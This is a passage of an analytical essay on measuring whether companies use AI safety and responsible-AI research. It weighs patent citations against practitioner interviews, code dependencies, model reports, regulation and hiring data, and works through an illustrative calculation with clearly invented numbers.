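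The same bias can affect trends. Suppose companies later use 200 papers on testing and policy and 80 on watermarks and filters. Their total use of safety research has grown by 40%, from 200 papers to 280. But patents would now cite about two papers from the first group and eight from the second, so the number of cited papers would fall from 11 to 10.

A funder who relied on patent citation rates might cut support for testing because it seemed to have no effect on industry, just as companies were coming to depend on it. Comparing similar kinds of research would be safer. For example, companies often patent both privacy algorithms and computer vision algorithms, so a gap between their citation rates would be more informative than a gap between computer vision and model cards.

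## Other records of whether safety research is used

Few of the AI practitioners interviewed before 2022 knew of the free tools for checking a model's fairness or explaining its output. Since 2023, many have said they use such tools at work. The data in both large patent studies end in 2022, so the patents they covered may have cited little responsible AI research partly because companies were not yet using much of it.

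Interviews are one of several alternatives to counting patents. Each records something different, and most depend on people with an interest in the answer.

| Record | What it can show | Who controls it | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and surveys | People say they use a method, and how | Researchers and the people who agree to talk | Small samples, flattering answers |
| Public code and software dependencies | A program includes a tool based on research | Programmers and their employers | Misses private code, counts tools nobody runs |
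| Model reports and safety frameworks | A developer says it used a method on a particular model | The developer | Omits secrets and failures, may cite nothing |
| Laws, standards and certificates | Officials or auditors adopted an idea | Governments, standards bodies, auditors | Shows a requirement, not its effect |
| Staff movements and job postings | A company wanted certain skills | Employers and employees | Doesn't show what people did with the skills |

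### Asking practitioners

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI work in industry published between 2019 and August 2025. Most (106) used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people in their workplaces, so nearly all the evidence is what practitioners say they do.

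One of the clearest changes is in the use of software toolkits. Researchers in the early studies often had to introduce participants to tools such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, but participants in recent studies were already using them to audit products. Some had also customized SHAP and LIME, two published methods for estimating which inputs influenced a model's decision. For example, a bank might use SHAP to find that a short credit history counted most in a loan refusal.

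Fairness testing also became more regular, a form of uptake that doesn't require a patent. Early participants said they discovered bias "by happenstance" or started a check after a chat at the water cooler, while some later participants had dedicated testing procedures.

Most of the comparisons behind this trend are between different people, which makes it less certain. As companies created more responsible AI jobs, researchers could recruit more people who held them, and those people would know the tools. One study in the review avoids this problem because Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as important, but this is evidence of growing awareness, which is easier to achieve than use in practice.

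Practitioners also misuse the tools. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and explained away suspicious behavior by their models. Participants in a 2022 study tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, which often fails because other details, such as job titles, can reveal it. A 2023 study found practitioners applying every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then using the ones they picked to argue that a model was fair. A count of users would include all of these people as successes.

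More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 report that the available tools and guidelines are too general. This may help explain the low patent counts, because teams that barely have time to run existing fairness tests are unlikely to invent new ones.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine have written studies of the kind they reviewed. This is a reason to treat the results with some caution but not to dismiss them, since the review reports plenty that is unflattering to industry. A bigger limitation is that only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, and most looked at older predictive systems, such as those that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they expect different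 pressures. So far, interviews are no better than patents at showing what the frontier developers do.

### Code and software dependencies

Septiandri and colleagues found public code for 49% of the responsible AI papers they studied, but the papers' own researchers may have written much of it. Software dependencies are better evidence that other people use the research. A dependency is software that a program needs to run, and programmers normally list a program's dependencies in a file. If a public program for scoring loans lists Fairlearn, someone outside the Fairlearn team probably chose to include it.

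The history of a dependency file can also show, for example, that a project added Fairlearn in March 2023 and removed it a year later, whereas a patent citation stays in the record long after a company abandons the method.

The main weakness is that companies keep most of their product code private. Public code also contains student exercises and abandoned experiments, which researchers would have to remove. Some dependencies are also accidental. A programmer may install a charting package that requires a fairness toolkit and never use the toolkit.

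Download counts include private users but are easy to misread. One company's automatic testing system can generate 73,000 downloads a year by reinstalling a toolkit 200 times a day.

IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit combines methods from many papers, so a dependency on it doesn't reveal which paper's method a program uses. Researchers would have to search the program for the particular function, which is feasible for public code.

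Dependencies, like patents, are biased toward research that can become software. A new fairness metric might appear in thousands of programs, but dependencies would not record a paper that persuades a company not to release a model.

### What developers say about their own models

Model reports come closest to showing whether a developer used a piece of research, because they describe what the developer did to a particular model. They are also available for companies that file few patents. For example, Anthropic's account of training Claude on its constitution is much better evidence of use than anything in the company's patents.

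Researchers could collect all the leading developers' reports and count the safety papers they cite. Nobody appears to have published such a study, although it would take much less work than matching millions of patent citations. Researchers would need to search for the names of methods and tests as well as formal references, because a developer may report running a well-known test without citing the paper that introduced it.

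However, the developer decides what goes into the report. It can describe the safety methods that worked and leave out the ones it tried and dropped. It may cite its own papers more readily than a competitor's. Reports also vary in length, so a company that moved from a 10-page report to a 90-page one would seem to have started using much more research. Comparing the same section of each report, such as the one on tests for dangerous abilities, would reduce this problem.

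Counting developers' papers is easier, but they are a poor substitute for reports. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities, and used a language model to help identify 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They left out system cards.

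The team divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this measure, safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. (The 20% and 14% that result from dividing 255 by 1,272 and 438 by 3,140 are too high, because those totals exclude the safety papers themselves.)

The companies' safety research was mostly about aligning and testing models before release. Strauss's team searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with risks after release, such as "hospital", "phishing" and "sycophancy", and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Keywords are a crude test, since a paper about doctors might never use the word "hospital" or "clinician". But some gaps are too large for word choice to explain. Only about six company papers dealt with how models influence people's behavior, and none covered addiction or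 emotional attachment to chatbots.

Companies use moderation and filtering widely, but only four papers in the database, from companies and universities combined, addressed them. Someone judging companies by their papers would conclude that they had little interest in filters. Patents could easily give the opposite impression, because filters are among the easier safety techniques to patent.

Citations between papers don't show whether safety research is used in practice either. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Those citations show influence on other researchers, which may not lead to use in a product. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that research funded by large technology companies is more insular, so some of the companies' lead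 may come from a group of researchers who mostly cite one another.

A single missing paper can also change the totals greatly. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the database. Including it would raise the citations to OpenAI's generative AI research by almost three-quarters, from 17,709 to about 30,700. A study of whether safety research is used needs to include research of this kind.

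### Policies, laws and standards

Some research reaches companies as rules for employees to follow. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of Salesforce, which set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018 and has its product teams practice "consequence scanning". Before building a product, a team discusses its possible effects, including unintended ones. SAP has an internal committee and an outside panel on AI ethics, and is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

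An ISO 42001 certificate is better evidence than a company's own word because an outside auditor has to approve it. But the standard covers how an organization manages its AI, so a company could have excellent procedures for reviewing a hiring tool and still release one that treats older applicants unfairly.

Laws can also spread research. According to Septiandri and colleagues, the draft EU AI Act refers to model cards and to datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from and what it contains. Both originated in academic papers. If a law or a customer's contract calls for such a document, a company may write one on its lawyers' advice without anyone there reading the original paper.

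Studies of practitioners show how strongly regulation can influence practice. In all four surveys that compared priorities within responsible AI, practitioners ranked privacy first, and many in Europe said they had learned about it through the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Their companies may well use privacy research because of the GDPR, but a patent is unlikely to record that.

Laws rarely cite papers, so researchers tracing the influence of safety research through legislation would have to start with the expert reports and impact assessments behind a law. They would then have to check what companies did in response to the law. Finding an idea in a law shows that it influenced officials, but they may have heard it from a lobbyist rather than a researcher.

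### Hiring and staff movements

Job records can show whether companies want people who know safety research. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) uses them in a study of more than 8,700 companies. Ahmed and Jia found 125 sets of published responsible AI principles and compared the companies that had them with the rest.

The odds that a company had adopted principles were 22% higher for each one-unit increase in the measure of job postings for AI researchers, and 28% higher for each one-unit increase in collaboration with university researchers. The odds were 19% higher for companies whose scientists had trained at one of the 50 departments that published the most responsible AI research. These increases are small in absolute terms because few companies had any principles. For example, 22% higher odds would raise a 1.4% chance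 to 1.7%.

The results fit the idea that scientists bring concern about responsible AI from universities. The results might also arise because richer companies hire more scientists and have more staff to write principles.

Publishing principles is very different from using research, though it occasionally affects a company's decisions. In 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract and said the work might conflict with its new AI principles. Other companies have published principles and later cut their ethics teams.

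Ahmed and Jia also found that whether a company had principles was related to how much AI research it published, but not to its AI patents. So patents were a poor guide even to which companies would make a public promise about responsible AI.

### Four explanations of low patent citation

Patents may seldom cite responsible AI papers because companies don't use the research, because they use it without patenting the results, or because the research is too recent. For papers by companies, another possible reason is that the companies published them to influence regulators or improve their reputations, with no plan to use them in products.

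The fourth explanation comes from a 2026 working paper by Ahmed, Polidoro and Das on the GDPR and responsible AI. The paper is known only through a brief summary by Ahmed and colleagues, who write that patent citations suggest companies' publications "may serve regulatory or reputational functions". Patent citations alone can't show which explanation is right, since the other three also predict few citations, but each of the four makes some predictions that the others don't.

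| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Companies don't use the research | Interviews, code and model reports also show little use, even of older papers |
| Companies use it but don't patent the results | Those records show a lot of use, and the few patents on safety techniques cite safety papers at a normal rate |
| The research is too recent | The gap with conventional AI disappears when researchers compare papers of the same age |
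| Companies publish for regulators or reputation | Patents neglect companies' papers more than similar university papers, and companies publish more as new rules approach |

The practitioner studies support the first explanation for fairness and explainability tools before 2022, but not since then. That explanation is clearly wrong for training from human feedback.

Frontier developers describe safety methods that they have not patented, which is good evidence for the second explanation in their case. IBM could be a test case for older companies. It owns many of the patents that cite responsible AI research, but Septiandri and colleagues note that in 2020 it shifted its focus away from leading in patents. If its citations to responsible AI papers fall while its engineers keep using the same tools, the fall will reflect a change in patenting.

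Recency must explain some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much by comparing papers of the same age. The first and third explanations can also both apply to the same paper. For example, a company might have ignored a 2019 fairness paper until 2023, then started using it and applied for a patent that has not yet appeared.

The evidence on the fourth explanation is mixed. A rough calculation from Ahmed's totals suggests that patents cite universities' responsible AI papers about as often as their conventional ones, but cite companies' responsible AI papers only half as often as the companies' conventional ones. The explanation predicts this pattern, but the calculation depends on a guess about how many papers each group published.

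The timing is weaker evidence that companies publish this research to satisfy regulators. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, but companies' share of papers at the main responsible AI conferences stayed between about 20% and 23% from 2018 to 2022. The conferences were growing, so the number of company papers could still have risen. The motive is also unclear from the papers' subjects. Companies write a lot about explaining AI decisions, which could please regulators but could also help sell a product.

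A company can publish research for its reputation and still use it. AI Fairness 360 was good publicity for IBM, and practitioners use it.

The explanations can combine to produce a large gap. Ignoring citations to papers that nobody uses, the ratio between two fields' citation rates is

*R* = (*u*₁/*u*₂) × (*p*₁/*p*₂) × (*q*₁/*q*₂) × (*a*₁/*a*₂),

where *u* is the share of papers that companies use, *p* is the chance that this use leads to a patent, *q* is the chance that the patent cites the paper, and *a* is the share of those citations that have appeared so far. The fourth explanation would lower *u* for companies' own papers.

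In a hypothetical example, suppose companies use responsible AI papers half as often as conventional ones, are a third as likely to patent the results, and are equally likely to cite the paper when they do. Suppose also that the share of eventual citations that has appeared so far is two-thirds as large for responsible AI papers. Then *R* = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 = 1/9. Patents would cite conventional AI papers nine times as often, although companies used them only twice as often.

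### How to test patent citations against known use

Researchers could measure how well patent citations reflect use in two ways. They could start with techniques that companies are known to use and check whether patents cite the papers that introduced them. They could also start with patents that cite safety papers and check whether products use the inventions.

Suppose the researchers use model reports, dependency files and confidential interviews with engineers to find 80 safety techniques in use (all numbers here are invented). They identify the paper that introduced each technique before looking at any patents, so that they can't choose a paper because patents cite it. If patents cite 12 of the 80 papers, then patent citations detect 15% of the research in use.

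The researchers then examine a separate collection of 1,000 safety papers, 50 of which are cited in patents. Those 50 papers are cited by 120 patents. Of these patents, 70 describe something in a product, and for 45 of the 70, the product uses the method from the cited paper. These 45 patents cite 26 different papers. Other records show that companies use four more of the 50 papers in ways unrelated to the patents, so companies use 30 of the 50, or 60%.

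Together, the two results give an estimate of total use. If the 30 papers are 15% of all those in use, companies use 200 of the 1,000. In general,

*u* = *cv*/*s*,

where *c* is the share of papers that patents cite, *v* is the share of cited papers that companies use, and *s* is the share of used papers that patents cite. In this case, *u* = 0.05 × 0.6/0.15 = 20%.

The researchers should do the same for conventional AI. Suppose patents cite 150 of 1,000 conventional papers, and companies use 90 of those 150. If patents cite the papers behind 36 of 80 conventional techniques in use, *s* is 45%, and the estimate is again 200 papers (90 / 0.45). Patents would then cite conventional AI research three times as often as safety research, even though companies used both equally.

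| Invented results | Safety | Conventional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the collection | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Papers that patents cite | 50 | 150 |
| Cited papers that companies use | 30 | 90 |
| Share of known techniques with a cited paper | 15% | 45% |
| Estimated papers in use | 200 | 200 |

A sample of 80 techniques would give only a rough answer. The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 80 is about 9% to 24%, so the number of safety papers in use could be about 120 to 340. A sample of 320 would narrow the range to about 155 to 260, but there may not be that many safety techniques with good evidence of use.

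The choice of techniques could also bias the result. Techniques that outsiders know about come disproportionately from companies that publish a lot, and these companies may have less interest in patents. If so, the test would make patent citations look like a worse measure than they are. The researchers could check by calculating *s* separately for techniques found in reports, in code and in interviews. If the three figures were similar, this bias would be less of a concern.

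Linking patents to products would probably take the most work. Some companies list on their websites which patents cover which products, because in the United States this notice can make it easier to collect damages from infringers. But owners of method patents generally don't need to give notice, and many safety techniques are methods. For those, researchers would have to read technical documents or ask the inventors. If they couldn't tell whether a patent was used, they should report it as unknown, since counting it as unused would make *v* too low.

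### What could happen if funders rewarded patent citations

If a funder gave larger grants to research groups whose safety papers had more patent citations, the easiest response for a group would be to ask a friendly company's attorney to add its papers to a disclosure statement. If 20 universities each got five uncited papers listed this way, they would add 100 papers to a count like Septiandri's, which found only 97, without any company changing a model.

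Researchers could also file their own patents and cite their own research in them. Some would switch from working on tests and release policies to working on filters and watermarks, which are easier to patent. Others might delay publishing a safety method until they had filed an application, because publishing first can rule out a patent in Europe. Developers would then learn about the method later.

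A reward would also remove one advantage of patent citations, which is that nobody gains much by exaggerating them.

Research on legal compliance shows how a measure can lose its meaning. Deng and colleagues describe Edelman's work on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. The laws were vague about what employers had to do, so companies created personnel departments and formal procedures, which courts accepted as signs of good faith even where the treatment of workers had not changed. Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy, where companies adopted the paperwork of compliance without necessarily protecting people's data better. These companies were responding to legal risk, not grants, so the cases don't show how quickly patent citations would lose their meaning.

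Rewards for citations and patents have had similar effects. After Italy began considering citation counts in academic promotions, Italian researchers cited one another more. When local governments in China subsidized patents, applications increased, but many of the additional patents had narrower claims.

Some pressure to make research usable would be reasonable, since practitioners complain that much of it is too abstract for their work. Septiandri's team suggested patent clinics for this purpose, but a funder could support practical work without patents. Of the 161 studies in the practitioner review, 19 proposed tools for a particular industry, use or stage of development, and researchers designed many of these with their intended users. One example is Farsight, which helps people spot possible harms while building a prototype with a language model. Its designers worked with ten industry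 practitioners. A funder could pay for more projects like this and check a year later whether the practitioners were still using the tool.
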